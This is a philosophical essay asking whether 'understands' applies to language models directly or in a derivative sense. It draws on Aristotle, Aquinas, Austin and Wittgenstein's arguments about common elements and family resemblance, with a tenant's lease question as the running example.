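# Can "understanding" apply to AI systems in a derivative sense?

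## The question, and the ways one word can cover different cases

People often say that an AI system "understands" a question or a document, and philosophers disagree about what this means. On one reading, the word means exactly what it means when people apply it to each other. On another, it has a derivative sense, which applies to the machine only through the word's use for people. On a third, it is a convenient way of speaking that ascribes no understanding at all.

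A tenant has a twelve-month lease that began on 1 October. One clause allows her, once six months have passed, to end the lease with two months' written notice. She pastes the lease into a language model and asks whether she can leave at the end of June. The model correctly replies that she can if she gives written notice by the end of April. She tells a friend that the model "understood the clause."

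A language model is a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input is text, split into words or parts of words, and the output is a probability for every piece that might come next. During training, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to make that piece more probable. To produce text, a program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing the text. They often also connect it to tools such as a search engine. In the tenant's case, the text to continue was her lease and her question, and the program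 produced the answer piece by piece.

### Direct and derivative senses

A word has a *direct sense* in a case if it applies there without depending on another use. A sense is *derivative* if one can explain or grasp it only through a prior use of the same word. "Prior" here means earlier in the order of explanation, not earlier in time. For example, engineers named the computer mouse after the animal, but the device's name is no longer derivative, because a child can learn it without ever having heard of the animal.

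The study of this kind of dependence goes back to Aristotle. In the simplest case, two things share both a name and its definition. *Aristotle on Comparison* (Comay del Junco, 2022) gives the example of a Gala apple and a fire engine, which are both red. At the other extreme, two things share only a name, like a river bank and a bank that lends money. Aristotle was most interested in the cases in between. A body can be healthy, and so can a diet, because it produces or preserves health, or a complexion, because it is a sign of health. Aristotle describes such words as said "towards one thing" (*pros hen*). Many scholars now call this core-dependence, and a *core-dependent use* of a word is one explained by its relation to a central case.

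According to Comay del Junco, a use of a word is derivative when the account of that use includes the account of the core use and adds something to it ("productive of", "a sign of"), but the account of the core use does not include the account of the derivative one. For example, one has to mention the health of a body to explain what makes a diet healthy, but one can explain what makes a body healthy without mentioning diets.

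It isn't quite enough, though, because a contrived definition can connect almost any two uses of a word. Christopher Shields, another Aristotle scholar, made the point with an invented property: being within several hundred miles of a river bank and carrying on the right sort of financial transactions. If any relation would do, the lending bank would get its name from the river bank. So the relation has to be the reason the word applies. Shields requires a causal link between the two cases. Comay del Junco thinks he may be right but does not rely on this requirement.

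Anyone who holds that "understands" is core-dependent when said of a machine must therefore explain the relation to the core case. One possible relation is that the model was trained on the writing of people who understand. It is easier to defend a claim about the model's reply. In *Portraying Analogy*, James F. Ross includes "brilliant" among the words that characterise a thing through its relations to other things. We can call both a writer and her book brilliant, although the book can't think. We could call the model's reply intelligent in much the same way, but the tenant's claim that the model understood was about the model itself.

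### Analogy in Aquinas and Cajetan

Medieval theologians took over the example of health to explore how anyone could speak about God without changing the sense of the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* describes their threefold division: univocal words always keep the same sense, purely equivocal words have quite different senses, and analogical words fall between. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas classed words used of both God and creatures as analogical. His *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated as *Of God and His Creatures*) lists the animal that has health, the medicine that produces it, the food that preserves it and the urine that is a sign of it.

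Aquinas also noticed that the order in which a word applies to things can reverse the order of the things themselves. A medicine's power to heal comes before the animal's recovery, as cause before effect. Yet in *Summa Theologica*, he applies "healthy" primarily to the animal and only secondarily to the medicine, because people know the power through its effect and name it from that effect. Calling a use of a word "derivative" therefore doesn't imply that the thing it describes is inferior. A machine might one day handle leases better than any lawyer, and "understand" could still be derivative when applied to the machine.

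The later Dominican Cajetan wrote a treatise on analogy in 1498, which Ross regards as the last systematic explanation of the subject since the Middle Ages. According to Ward, in *Aristotle on Homonymy*, both Aquinas and Cajetan separated two kinds. Analogy of attribution covers "healthy" and is close to core-dependence. Analogy of proportion has four terms, A : B :: C : D, and both men thought that only this kind was properly called analogy. This pattern also comes from Aristotle, who asks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* whether the many things people call good are united by coming from one good, by contributing to one, or by analogy, "as sight is in the body, so is reason in the soul". A table of medieval cases, *examples of analogical predication* (2020), lists "seeing", said of the eye and of the intellect, under Aquinas's *De veritate*. The word applies to the intellect when we say the tenant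 sees that the clause lets her go.

An analogy of proportion, such as "feathers are to birds as scales are to fish", can be read in either direction. Ward therefore allows for related uses of a word whose accounts overlap although none comes first. The analogy gives a derivative sense only where one of the pairs has to come first in the explanation, as bodily sight plausibly does for "see".

Metaphor does have a direction. Ross contrasts sowing seeds with sowing dissension, and he identifies metaphor by an asymmetry. Some words that can replace "sow" in the literal use can't replace it in the metaphorical one, although part of what they imply carries over. For example, a farmer can drill seed into a field, but "drill" doesn't work with dissension, even though the idea of starting something that will grow still applies.

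| Relation | Example | Are the two things alike? | Does one use depend on the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance ambiguity | river bank, lending bank | No | No |
| Metaphor | sowing seeds, sowing dissension | In some respect | Yes, while people still hear the metaphor |
| Core-dependent use | healthy body, healthy diet | They need not be | Yes |
| Analogy of proportion | foot of a mountain, foot of a list | Their positions are, not the things | Only if one pair comes first |
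| Extension by similarity | the rodent, the computer mouse | Yes | Not for that reason alone |

Wittgenstein added cases that don't fit neatly into any such table, such as "strain" applied to both an arm and a mind. Two of his ideas are quite relevant to machines. One is family resemblance, in which overlapping similarities connect a word's cases. The other is secondary use, in which a word keeps its familiar meaning in a new context, but only for people who know its primary use.

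### Similarity and dependence come apart

In *The Meaning of a Word*, a 1940 paper, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought it plain that things need not be alike to share a word. His first example is "healthy". Exercise and lentils do not resemble a healthy body, but we call them healthy because of what they do for the body. His next is the foot of a mountain and the foot of a list. The relations are alike, since each foot is the lowest part of something, but a foot is not a relation, and someone who heard only that the two feet were similar would look for the wrong thing. Later he adds the cricket bat, the cricket ball and the cricket umpire, which have in common only that each has a part to play in the game. Soin (2022) concludes that, because there are so many different reasons for using one word, there cannot be a single theory of universals, the supposed common natures that general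 words stand for.

So a word's use can be derivative without similarity between the things it describes. Similar things can also share a word without either use being derivative. A human being and an ox are alike in many ways, but Aristotle counts both as animals in the same sense, and neither use of "animal" derives from the other.

Cases that combine likeness and dependence are instructive. At the opening of the *Categories*, Aristotle says that a man and a picture of a man are both "animals", though with different accounts. Cameron (2014), in *Is Ground Said-in-Many-Ways?*, points out that the accounts still overlap, because explaining what the picture is requires mentioning the man. The word applies to the picture derivatively because of this dependence, not because the picture looks like him. His twin brother looks more like him than any portrait does, but the twin is an animal in the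 ordinary, non-derivative sense.

Suppose someone shows that the model in the tenant's remark resembles a person who understands leases, in its replies or even in its inner workings. The resemblance might be a reason to say that the model understands in the direct sense, just as a man's twin is also a man. Or it might only explain why people use the word, as when they call the figure in a portrait "a man". A defender of the derivative reading must also show that the use of "understands" for machines depends on its use for people.

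Austin describes two ways in which extension by similarity can go further than anyone intended. In one, B gets A's name because it resembles A, C gets it because it resembles B, and so on until the last item has nothing recognisable in common with the first. In the other, a word such as "fascist", his example, starts out standing for several features at once, and people then apply it to things that have only one of them. Austin calls these later senses "incomplete", and two things that bear the word in incomplete senses need not resemble each other at all. "Understands" might be incomplete in this way when applied to a model, which would then have only some of the features that go together in people. Whether this use would also be derivative depends on whether one can explain it without mentioning the full one.

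The debate could become an argument only about how many senses "understanding" has. Austin recalls a dispute over whether "exist" has one sense for material objects and another for sense data. He and his opponent agreed that the uses were related in the way those of "healthy" are, but only his opponent called that "having two senses". If Comay del Junco is right, Aristotle himself wavered, classing "healthy" in the *Topics* among words whose uses share only a name, but no longer doing so in the *Metaphysics*. Two people could likewise agree on every way in which machine "understanding" depends on the human kind and still disagree about whether to call it a second sense.

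One of Aristotle's tests is that if a word applies to two things in the same sense, it should be possible to rank them by it. Cameron's example is that a professor cannot be sharper than a knife, so "sharp" does not mean the same of both. The tenant, however, can sensibly say that the model understood the clause better than the letting agent did. This is only limited evidence that "understood" has a single sense, because Aristotle may also have allowed comparisons across core-dependent uses. Comay del Junco argues that he did, since he ranked health as a greater good than the things that produce it, although "good" does not have the same account in the two cases. Shields reads the passage differently, and thinks that "good" has one sense throughout. If Comay del Junco is right, passing the test does not show that the sense is the same, though failing it still shows a difference.

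### What people count as understanding a clause

However the word works, people agree fairly well on how to find out whether someone has understood a clause like the tenant's. They ask her to explain it, for instance by saying why the end of April matters. They ask her to apply it to a new case, such as a flatmate whose identical lease began on 1 February, so that June is too early to leave. They see whether she corrects a mistake, such as the agent's claim that the clause requires six months' notice. They also ask her to put the clause in her own words, and check that she keeps the condition about writing. Austin gives a comparable list for knowledge in "Other Minds" (1946). He says that someone can recognise, describe, reproduce or apply a thing depending on how well he knows it, which in turn depends on his past experience.

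A single right answer shows much less than these abilities do. The tenant asked a yes-or-no question, and a friend who had never opened the lease could have guessed yes. But she can also make all four requests of the model. Suppose it replies well to each. If understanding a clause consists in being able to do these things, then the model understands it in the direct sense, regardless of how much it resembles people. If the abilities are only signs of something else, as a clear complexion is a sign of health, we have to ask what they are signs of in a person, and whether the model could produce them without it, as rouge can produce a healthy colour in someone who is ill.

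## Strain, red leaves and dark vowels: Wittgenstein's case against the common element

People who think that something further lies behind these abilities often assume that if "understands" is true of everyone who can explain and apply a clause, those people must share some feature that makes it true. We would then need only ask whether the model has that feature too. Such a feature is a *common element*, present in every case a word covers and supposed to explain why one word covers them all. Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, dictated in 1934–35, attacks at length the assumption that there must be one. His leading example is "strain".

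### The bush in two pictures

We speak of strain and relaxation when a man holds a weight at arm's length and then puts it down, and also when he runs and then rests, thinks hard about a problem in Euclid and solves it, or tries to recall a name and finds it. If asked why we use the same words, we are likely to answer that the experiences have some element in common. When pressed to name the element, we say we don't know, but that there is obviously some similarity.

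Wittgenstein compares this answer with cases in which the question has a plain reply. If two pictures of different landscapes contain exactly the same bush, anyone can point to what they have in common. If two boxes of odds and ends each contain a toasting fork, someone who is told that "toasting fork" means the object found in both boxes can learn the word by sorting through them. Some experiences of joy and of fear share the feeling of a beating heart. In all these cases one can identify the shared thing without first judging that the two wholes are alike, and the landscapes might otherwise look nothing alike. So "they have a bush in common" gives more information than "they are similar".

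Nobody can point to anything like the bush in the case of strain. We can say that the two strains have something in common, as we do of the landscapes and the boxes, but here it means only that the strains are similar. That doesn't explain why they are similar enough to share a name, which is what we wanted to know.

Wittgenstein doesn't deny the similarity, and he allows that people can sometimes spell one out. We talk of looking for a word in our memory and of looking for a friend in the park. We can connect the two through intermediate cases, such as looking up a word's spelling in a dictionary. We can also name a feature that the dictionary and memory cases share, which is that we can't write the word down at first and then we can. But he adds that people need not have noticed any of this when they began to speak of searching their memories. A connection that someone works out afterwards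 may be real without having been anyone's reason for using the word.

### Feeling that two things are alike

Someone who gives up the common element might still say that she wouldn't call both things "strain" unless she felt that they were alike. Wittgenstein asks where this feeling is and when she had it. Imagining a heavy weight takes time, and so does imagining the search for a proof, so comparing them is a fairly complicated activity. It is hard to say when the feeling of similarity is supposed to occur.

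Wittgenstein accepts that there are feelings of this sort, but he points out that different things happen when people notice a similarity. When two colours are almost identical, we look back and forth and hesitate. A gardener who picks flowers of similar colours to avoid a strong contrast can easily tell them apart, and her glance slides from one to the other. A listener may sense that a passage is somehow like a theme before he can hear how it is a variation, because at certain turns he knows where he is in the theme.

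There isn't always a single relation to notice, either. Bluish green and yellowish green look close together in a band of colour that runs on through yellow to orange, but in other circumstances we would call them very dissimilar. Wittgenstein concludes that "similar" covers "a huge family of cases". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain the spread of words like "strain" by a single relation of similarity, because the same question then arises about "similar".

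Someone who believes in such a feeling may still insist that a similarity *must* have struck her before she used the same word. Wittgenstein replies that being struck by the similarity may consist, partly or wholly, in being inclined to use the same word. Where it does, being struck can't also explain the inclination. He compares this with saying that a man must know a tune before he can sing it, or must understand an order before he obeys it. In these sentences too, "must" suggests a preliminary step that often doesn't take place.

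### Light blue, dark blue and the patrician colours

"Strain" may seem a bad example, since a common element seems easy to find for a plain word like "blue". If asked why we call both a light patch and a dark patch "blue", we say that the second is blue too, not that it resembles the first.

Wittgenstein asks what the two patches have in common. The answer "They are both shades of blue" is a tautology, and another of his examples shows why it is hard to do better. A teacher shows a pupil two books, then a brick, then a glowing coal, and tells him that an invented word means whatever they have in common. The pupil guesses "book", then the shape of a brick, and finally "red". If he had to paint his answer and every object bore the same trademark, he would paint the trademark. But if every object has something red about it, he and the teacher would need a convention for what shape and shade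 to paint. Most of us, asked what various reds have in common, would say "Don't you see?", which doesn't point out a common element.

According to Wittgenstein, the right answer depends on the "game", meaning the practice in which someone asks the question. In one game, the player must answer by pointing to pure colours. Shown pink and orange, he points to pure red. Shown two greenish blues, he points to pure green and pure blue. In this game, light blue and dark blue definitely have something in common, while pure red and pure green have nothing in common.

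That last answer can change with the speaker's society and its colour words. Wittgenstein imagines a society in which patricians wear red and green and plebeians wear blue and yellow, with one colour word for each pair. A member of this society would say without hesitation that red and green are both patrician. In another society, light blue is called "Cambridge", dark blue is called "Oxford", and no word covers both. Someone there might say the two have nothing in common.

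One could fairly object that the patrician example changes the subject, since the red and green patches are alike only in their connection with a caste, much as exercise and lentils are alike in their connection with health. The man who says that Oxford blue and Cambridge blue have nothing in common could probably still see that they are closer to each other than to scarlet. So these examples don't show that resemblance between colours depends on vocabulary. They do show that "what these have in common" doesn't pick anything out until some practice determines what counts as an answer, so it can't explain how people came to have that practice. If a teacher says that "blue" means what two samples have in common, she hasn't told her pupil which similarity to go by. He may fetch another blue thing, but he might fetch a red one, and we would say that he had noticed some other similarity.

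### The vowels in order of darkness

The vowel example tests the argument further because it uses "darker" in two senses. Suppose someone has learned "darker" and "lighter" from colours and can paint a patch darker than a given sample. We ask him to arrange the five vowels in order of darkness. He may be puzzled and do nothing. But some people readily produce an order, usually i, e, a, o, u, with u the darkest, and can do so without imagining any colours. If we ask whether u is really darker than e, they will probably say that it isn't, but that it somehow gives a darker impression.

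Wittgenstein objects to saying that someone who calls one colour darker than another, and one vowel darker than another, "must" have seen something common to the two relations. Someone who sees wet pavements and says that it must have rained is relying on what usually makes pavements wet. The person who says "must" about the vowels has no such evidence, because he hasn't found that people who apply one word to two relations have generally noticed a shared feature. His claim therefore adds nothing to the fact that the other person used "darker" both times.

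If we ask the speaker for her reason, she may say that nothing made her use the word. She just used it, perhaps with the tone and gesture she uses for colours. We talk in much the same way of a deep well, a deep sound and a deep sorrow. Some people sort the days of the week into fat and lean, an example Wittgenstein later used to introduce secondary use.

### Counting meanings by explanations

Wittgenstein approaches the question of whether "darker" has two meanings through a simpler case. A pupil has learned "red" and "green" from coloured patches. We show him a heap of leaves, some a slightly reddish brown and others a slightly greenish yellow, and tell him to put the red leaves and the green leaves on separate heaps. He will probably sort them as we intended. One could argue that "red" had a new meaning here, because he would never have painted a brownish patch if we had asked him for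 a red one. But one could just as well say that the word kept its one meaning and that he applied it according to the circumstances, since the brownish leaves are the red ones in this heap.

Wittgenstein suggests that we may count a word as having two meanings if people give two explanations of it. The thought behind this opens the *Blue Book*, an earlier set of his dictations, where he says that to find out what the meaning of a word is, we should first ask what an explanation of its meaning looks like. We explain "bank" by pointing to the side of a river for one meaning and to the Bank of England for the other. But if a single sample was enough to teach "red", we can't say that the word has two meanings just because it covers both light red and dark red.

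Whether one sample is enough to teach a word depends on how learners naturally react. After seeing one red object, most people might fetch red things of any shade, while someone else might fetch only things close to the sample in shade. Our only evidence for saying that he doesn't see what all the reds have in common would be the things he fetches. People who all reacted as he does might well have two words, "red" and "reddish", with a sample for each.

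The criterion should be whether a learner who has one explanation of a word still *needs* another, since a parent may point to a poodle and later to a Great Dane without giving "dog" two meanings. Nobody who had learned "bank" only for rivers could apply it to the Bank of England without a second explanation, but the pupil with the leaves needed no further help.

Wittgenstein asks whether mental and bodily strain are "strains" in the same sense, but he doesn't apply the criterion to them. If we apply it, the answer depends on whether a learner needs a second explanation of the word. Suppose a child learns "strain" from heavy shopping bags and later, without prompting, complains that long division is a strain. She needed no second explanation, so for her the word has one meaning. Another child might be baffled by this use until someone explained that "strain" can also mean what you feel when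 a sum won't come out, and for him the word would have two meanings. My guess about how people would respond is not evidence, and comparing a tired arm with a hard sum would not help, so we would have to watch how people learn the word.

By this test "darker" has one meaning too, since nobody had to explain it again before asking about the vowels. Yet the person who says that u isn't *really* darker means to mark a difference, and Wittgenstein agrees that there is one. He says that he would certainly call the application to vowels "another usage of the words". We can hold two books next to each other to see which is darker, or paint a patch darker than both, and we do nothing like this with vowels. Even the request sounds different. Wittgenstein would ask for the vowels haltingly, perhaps with a sly smile, as if wondering whether the other person understood him. So a word can have one meaning,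 counted by explanations, and still have two usages. (Linguists have other tests for ambiguity, which need not give the same count.)

### No hidden difference behind the usage

Wittgenstein next imagines a man, B, who shows no such hesitation. Told to arrange things by darkness, B lays out a row of books, writes a series of animal names, and writes the vowels u, o, a, e, i. When we object that e surely isn't lighter than o in the way one book is lighter than another, he shrugs and says that it is lighter, isn't it?

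We may feel that B must have understood "darker" differently from us. Wittgenstein describes the picture behind this feeling. We imagine that normal people register the darkness of colours on one inner instrument and the darkness of sounds on another, while B registers both on a single instrument. But we have no evidence of such an instrument. We have seen only how B arranges things, and we say "must" because we are determined to see his behaviour through this picture.

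Wittgenstein thinks that once we have listed the ways in which comparing vowels differs from comparing books, we are free to speak of two games or of two parts of one game. It is then unclear what we add by saying that B used the word "in a different sense". He makes a similar point with two arrows that point towards each other. Most of us would say that they point in opposite directions. But an arrow facing a mirror also points towards its reflection, and someone thinking of this case might say that the two arrows point "the same way".

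Wittgenstein also uses an example from music. Most listeners say that the same note returns after every seven notes of the scale. If we ask why they call it the same, they can only say that it's a C again, or that we must be able to hear it. Wittgenstein then imagines a second listener who also applies "the same" to the dominant, the fifth note of the scale. Before we say that the two listeners hear different things, he wants us to be clear whether we are claiming some further difference between them or only redescribing the one we have observed.

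Wittgenstein connects this with a pupil who learns to "add 1", counts normally up to 100, and then writes 102 and 104, saying that he is doing the same as before. Wittgenstein denies that the teacher, in meaning the rule, had already taken every later step in her mind. Wittgenstein himself would go on to 101, just as he would say that "darker" is used differently of vowels, but not necessarily because a mental act justifies him.

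### What a later science might find

The strongest reason to resist this argument comes from words like "gold". For centuries people called many samples gold without being able to say what they had in common. Chemists eventually found that every atom of gold has 79 protons. Anyone who had said "They have something in common, though I don't know what" would have been right, and the question was worth investigating. Researchers might likewise discover what the strains or the dark vowels share.

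Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, have already proposed an account of effort, which is very close to strain. They argue that people experience effort when they resist a signal that prompts them to behave in some way. For a tired runner, the signal is fatigue, which prompts her to stop. For someone struggling with a software fault, it is frustration. Once the runner stops, her muscles are still tired, but the effort is over because she is no longer resisting anything. The account covers both physical and mental effort, which they think differ in degree. If they are right, holding up a weight and working on a problem in Euclid can share something that we can describe without the word "strain", as we can describe the bush without mentioning that the pictures are similar. It is less clear that the account covers Wittgenstein's person trying to recall a name, who may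 not be resisting any urge, although Holton and Holton allow for very brief signals.

It is an open question whether the brain also supplies a common element. Schmidt, Lebreton and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Motivation of Mental Versus Physical Effort*, start from findings that attention and weightlifting involve different brain systems, and ask whether one motivational system can drive both. *A neurometabolic mechanism involving dmPFC/dACC lactate in physical effort-based decision-making* reports that, with physical and mental tasks pooled, activity in a frontal region follows the level of effort people choose. By contrast, the review *A Piece of the Neuroeconomic Puzzle* describes computational modelling that separates how people value the two kinds of effort.

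The vowels also have a candidate for the common element. According to *Mimological Reveries?*, an article on sound and emotion in poetry, Gustav Fechner suggested in 1876 that a, e and i appear brighter and o and u darker. His grouping nearly matches the distinction between front and back vowels, which depends on tongue position. Tongue position correlates with the second formant, one of the frequencies at which a vowel's energy is concentrated. Wittgenstein's usual order runs from the front vowels i and e, through a, to the back vowels o and u. *Cross-modal associations and synesthesia*, a large online study, found that people with synaesthesia, who may, for example, experience colours when they hear sounds, matched vowels to colours in broadly the same way as people without it. *Implicit associations between individual properties of color and sound* reports that people associate higher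 pitch with lighter colours. Some researchers think that the nervous system encodes pitch and brightness in similar ways, but *Coloured hearing, colour music, colour organs*, a 2022 review, notes that robust evidence for this is missing.

Wittgenstein can accept all of this because he distinguishes causes from reasons. A speaker who has never heard of formants can't give them as her reason for calling u darker, but they might still be part of what causes her to say so. When she says that nothing made her use the word, she means that she had no reason, which doesn't rule out causes.

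He says little about those causes, but people's agreement needs explaining. The University of Hong Kong's *Seeing Aspects and Experiencing Meaning*, a set of lecture notes, observes that we naturally extend "face" to the surface of an ocean but would never extend "leg" to it. If nothing explained people's inclinations to use words in particular ways, it would be surprising that so many people shared them.

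Even so, finding a shared feature doesn't show that people go by it. Voices and strings produce a series of higher tones, or harmonics, above the main one. *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information* explains that a note's harmonics overlap most with those of the note one octave higher, next with those of the note an octave and a fifth higher, and then with those of the note two octaves higher. Someone who went by harmonics alone and counted notes two octaves apart as the same should therefore also count notes an octave and a fifth apart as the same, but Western musicians don't.

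Some people don't treat even notes an octave apart as the same. Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues (2019), in *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, asked listeners in the United States and Tsimane' listeners in the Amazon to sing back sequences of tones. Scientific American reported that the Americans recognised octaves, especially if they had musical training, but the Tsimane' did not perceive tones an octave apart as the same note. Jacoby and colleagues think that experience with a particular musical system may be responsible. The harmonics overlap in the same way in both places, so the overlap can't be enough to make people treat two notes as one. This is only indirect evidence about words, because the participants sang the notes rather than naming them, but the two groups closely resemble the two listeners Wittgenstein imagined.

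A discovery about the things themselves can correct our use of a word only if we let it, as we do with "gold" but not with "darker". A prospector who learns that his nugget is pyrite stops calling it gold. If someone tells us that the vowel i sounds darker to him than u, we don't measure the formants and tell him that he is wrong. We could start doing so, but that would change how we use the word. Wittgenstein doesn't discuss words like "gold" here. His argument still rules out citing an unknown common element as one's reason for using a word, or inferring from the shared word that there must be one. It leaves open whether there is one, and whether people might come to use the word according to it.

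### The tenant and the model

When we say that the tenant and the model both understand the clause, we can ask what they have in common. One answer is that both can work out that the flatmate may not leave in June. This is like pointing to the bush, because we can check it without first deciding whether the model understands. Another answer is that both have a grasp of the clause. If "a grasp" is explained only as what anyone who understands has, this answer is as uninformative as "they are both shades of blue".

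The same test applies to someone who denies that the model understands as the tenant does. He may say that the tenant must have used "understood" in a different sense, since something goes on in her that doesn't go on in the model. This resembles the claim that B must have a special instrument for darkness, except that we had no evidence that B differed from us inside, while nobody doubts that a neural network differs from a person. The question is whether people rely on that difference when they use the word. The tenant's friend doesn't examine her brain before agreeing that she has understood her lease. If "understands" works like "gold", what we find inside a person or a machine could still show that we were wrong, but if it works like "darker", it could not, unless we changed how we use the word.

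If we count meanings by counting explanations, "understood" seems to have a single meaning here. The tenant needed no new explanation of the word before she said it of the model, and her friend needed none to follow her. But the vowel example shows that a word can be used differently even without a new explanation. If asked whether the model *really* understood, the tenant might say "Well, not really", like the person who says that u isn't really darker. Or she might be as untroubled as the pupil with the leaves. The remark also has different consequences in the two cases. If the tenant understood the clause and still missed the deadline, her landlord can hold that against her, whereas nobody would hold it against the model. Wittgenstein would have us list such differences, and would not expect a further fact to settle whether they amount to a new sense.

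Anyone looking for a common element in understanding would have to find it among people first. Wittgenstein describes a game in which someone reads out familiar, foreign and invented words, and the listener says after each whether he understands it. When the listener tries to recall what happened in his mind, he finds many characteristic experiences but no single one he would call the experience of understanding. Wittgenstein also says that a pupil who is shown red samples doesn't always take a separate step of seeing what they have in common. In such cases, we count him as having understood "red" because he brings another red object. A model that sorts a list of leaf descriptions into red and green does something similar. But Wittgenstein's pupils are all human, and their natural reactions determine how much explanation they need. He doesn't consider whether the same performance would be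 enough to count as understanding in something that had learned to sort in another way.

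## The view that machines belong to the family of things that understand

Some writers have argued that language models belong, or could soon belong, among the things that understand. They use what Wittgenstein called *family resemblance*, in which members of a group resemble each other in different ways without needing to share any single feature. If people who understand a clause are related in this way, a model might count as understanding it because it resembles some of them in one way and others in another.

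### Games, tenants and blurred edges

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, imagines someone who defines a game as moving objects about on a surface according to certain rules. He replies that this person seems to be thinking of board games, but there are others. Later he compares different kinds of games. Card games have much in common with board games, but some features drop out and new ones appear. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it has nobody to beat. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun but isn't a contest. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities but no feature common to all games. He compares these similarities to the resemblances in a family, where some members share a build, others a way of walking and others an eye colour. He adds that a thread can be strong even if no single fibre runs its whole length.

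We can build such a pattern from the four things one might ask of the tenant: to explain the clause, apply it to a new case, correct a mistake about it and put it in her own words. Suppose four tenants can each do all but one of these, and each fails at a different one. For example, one can't explain the clause but never misapplies it, while another explains it well but gets the flatmate's dates wrong. Any two of them share exactly two abilities, but no ability is shared by all four. If we are willing to say that all four understand the clause, the word applies to them without a common element.

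One might reply that they do have something in common, since each can do at least three of the four things. Wittgenstein considers a simpler version, on which the common element is having one or other of the features. He calls this playing with words, like saying that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibres. "At least three" is harder to dismiss, because it excludes some people and could serve as a definition, but the definition would be new. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that if someone drew a sharp boundary around "game", he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one. The sharp concept would be related to his own as a picture with clear outlines is related to a blurred one.

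A concept can be useful even if its boundaries are blurred. "Stand roughly there", said while pointing, is usually a good enough instruction. According to Wittgenstein, we explain what a game is in a similar way, by giving examples and intending the learner to take them in a particular way. He denies that we use examples only because we can't put into words some feature that all games share. If he is right, learning "game" mostly from examples of the word in use doesn't count against a language model's understanding of it. There could still be an objection if the model takes the examples differently than people do.

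### The word list and the friendly face

Understanding might be an exception among such concepts, because what goes on in someone's mind when she understands is an obvious candidate for its common element. Wittgenstein tested this candidate with the word-list game in the *Brown Book*. When he said of each word whether he understood it, no single experience occurred every time. "Tree" came with a feeling of "of course". "Corroboration" made him pause and vaguely remember a case of helping. "Gadget" reminded him of a man who always used the word. When he heard "spinthariscope", he guessed that it was some scientific instrument, tried to work out the meaning from the word's derivation, failed and said "no". In many cases he noticed only the word and his own answer.

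He imagines someone objecting that *something* must have happened when he understood "tree", unless his mind was elsewhere. He replies that he may have had a homely feeling, but he doesn't remember having it whenever he hears the word, and he suspects that it comes from sitting and philosophising about understanding. The game relies on one man's report of his own mind, and people can overlook things in their own minds, so it can't rule out something that always accompanies understanding. But it suggests that we probably don't rely on such an accompaniment when we say that we have understood.

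Wittgenstein sees that this might seem to turn us into automatons for part of the time, and answers that in one sense it does and in another it doesn't. When someone talks to us with a kindly, changing expression, his face might look blank at a given instant if we saw that instant alone, but we don't say that his kindliness was interrupted. Similarly, "understanding a word" may refer to "the whole environment" of the event rather than to what happens while we hear or say the word. Speaking with understanding differs from speaking like a parrot, but the difference need not be present at every moment.

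This helps defenders of machine understanding, who no longer have to find an inner experience of comprehension behind each word the model produces. It also helps critics, who can point out that the tenant's environment includes a flat, a landlord, rent and a wish to leave in June, while the model's includes none of these.

*Philosophical Investigations* 531 and 532 apply the idea of a varied concept to understanding. We speak of understanding a sentence when we could replace it with another that says the same, but also when no other would do, as with a line of a poem. A tenant understands a clause in her lease in the first way if she can paraphrase it, whereas someone who understands the line of poetry knows what a paraphrase would lose. Wittgenstein asks whether "understanding" therefore has two meanings. He would rather say that both kinds of use make up his concept of understanding, because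 he wants to apply the word to all of this. He doesn't treat either use as derived from the other.

A defender of the family view would add what models do with leases as one more kind of use. But Wittgenstein's remarks about faces in the *Brown Book* show that we can't settle whether it belongs by counting shared features. He describes a family of friendly faces, with one main branch marked by a certain kind of eyes and another by a certain kind of mouth. The same eyes can look unfriendly under a different forehead, and they also appear in the family of unfriendly faces. Similarly, an ability that is a good mark of understanding in a person might count for less in a different setting. For instance, a neat paraphrase from the tenant is better evidence of understanding than the same paraphrase from someone who has memorised a guide to leases. A defender of machine understanding has to argue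 that the model's abilities still count as marks of understanding, given everything else that is true of it.

### Two arguments for admitting language models

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that "understanding" covers many things connected by family resemblance, and that critics of language models wrongly assume it names one uniform thing that models lack. Sahlgren and Carlsson criticize the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for defining understanding as pairing an expression with the correct meaning.

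Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish structural understanding, which enables someone to produce coherent language, from referential understanding (picking out the right things in the world), social understanding (grasping what others intend) and possibly performative understanding (carrying out an action). They draw these distinctions from cases like the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split". Someone might show that she understands it by using the phrase correctly in an essay on acrobatics, pointing to a person who is doing it, drawing it, or trying it, even if she falls. In another case, a man carrying a heavy load walks towards a closed door and calls out "door!" A bystander who answers "yes, it is" understands the word but misses the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that language models have structural understanding, and they see no theoretical reason why it shouldn't count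 as real.

They add a *reductio* of the view that understanding consists in grasping a speaker's intentions. A simple scripted program that phones a restaurant to book a table can sort the replies into a fixed list of intentions. On this view, the program would understand language more fully than a model with near-human reading comprehension scores. The argument works only if sorting replies into a fixed list amounts to grasping intentions, which a critic can deny.

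Their main argument also has a gap. In the backflip example, they speak of different *criteria* for understanding the instruction, but later of different *types* of understanding. If the four are types, a model can have one completely and lack the rest, just as someone can play chess well and tennis badly. If they are criteria for a single achievement, a model that meets only one has given us one piece of evidence for understanding and perhaps three against it. Family resemblance allows either reading. We do say that a retired gymnast still understands the instruction although she can no longer carry it out, which suggests that no single criterion is indispensable. But she fails only one of the four, so her case doesn't show that meeting just one is enough.

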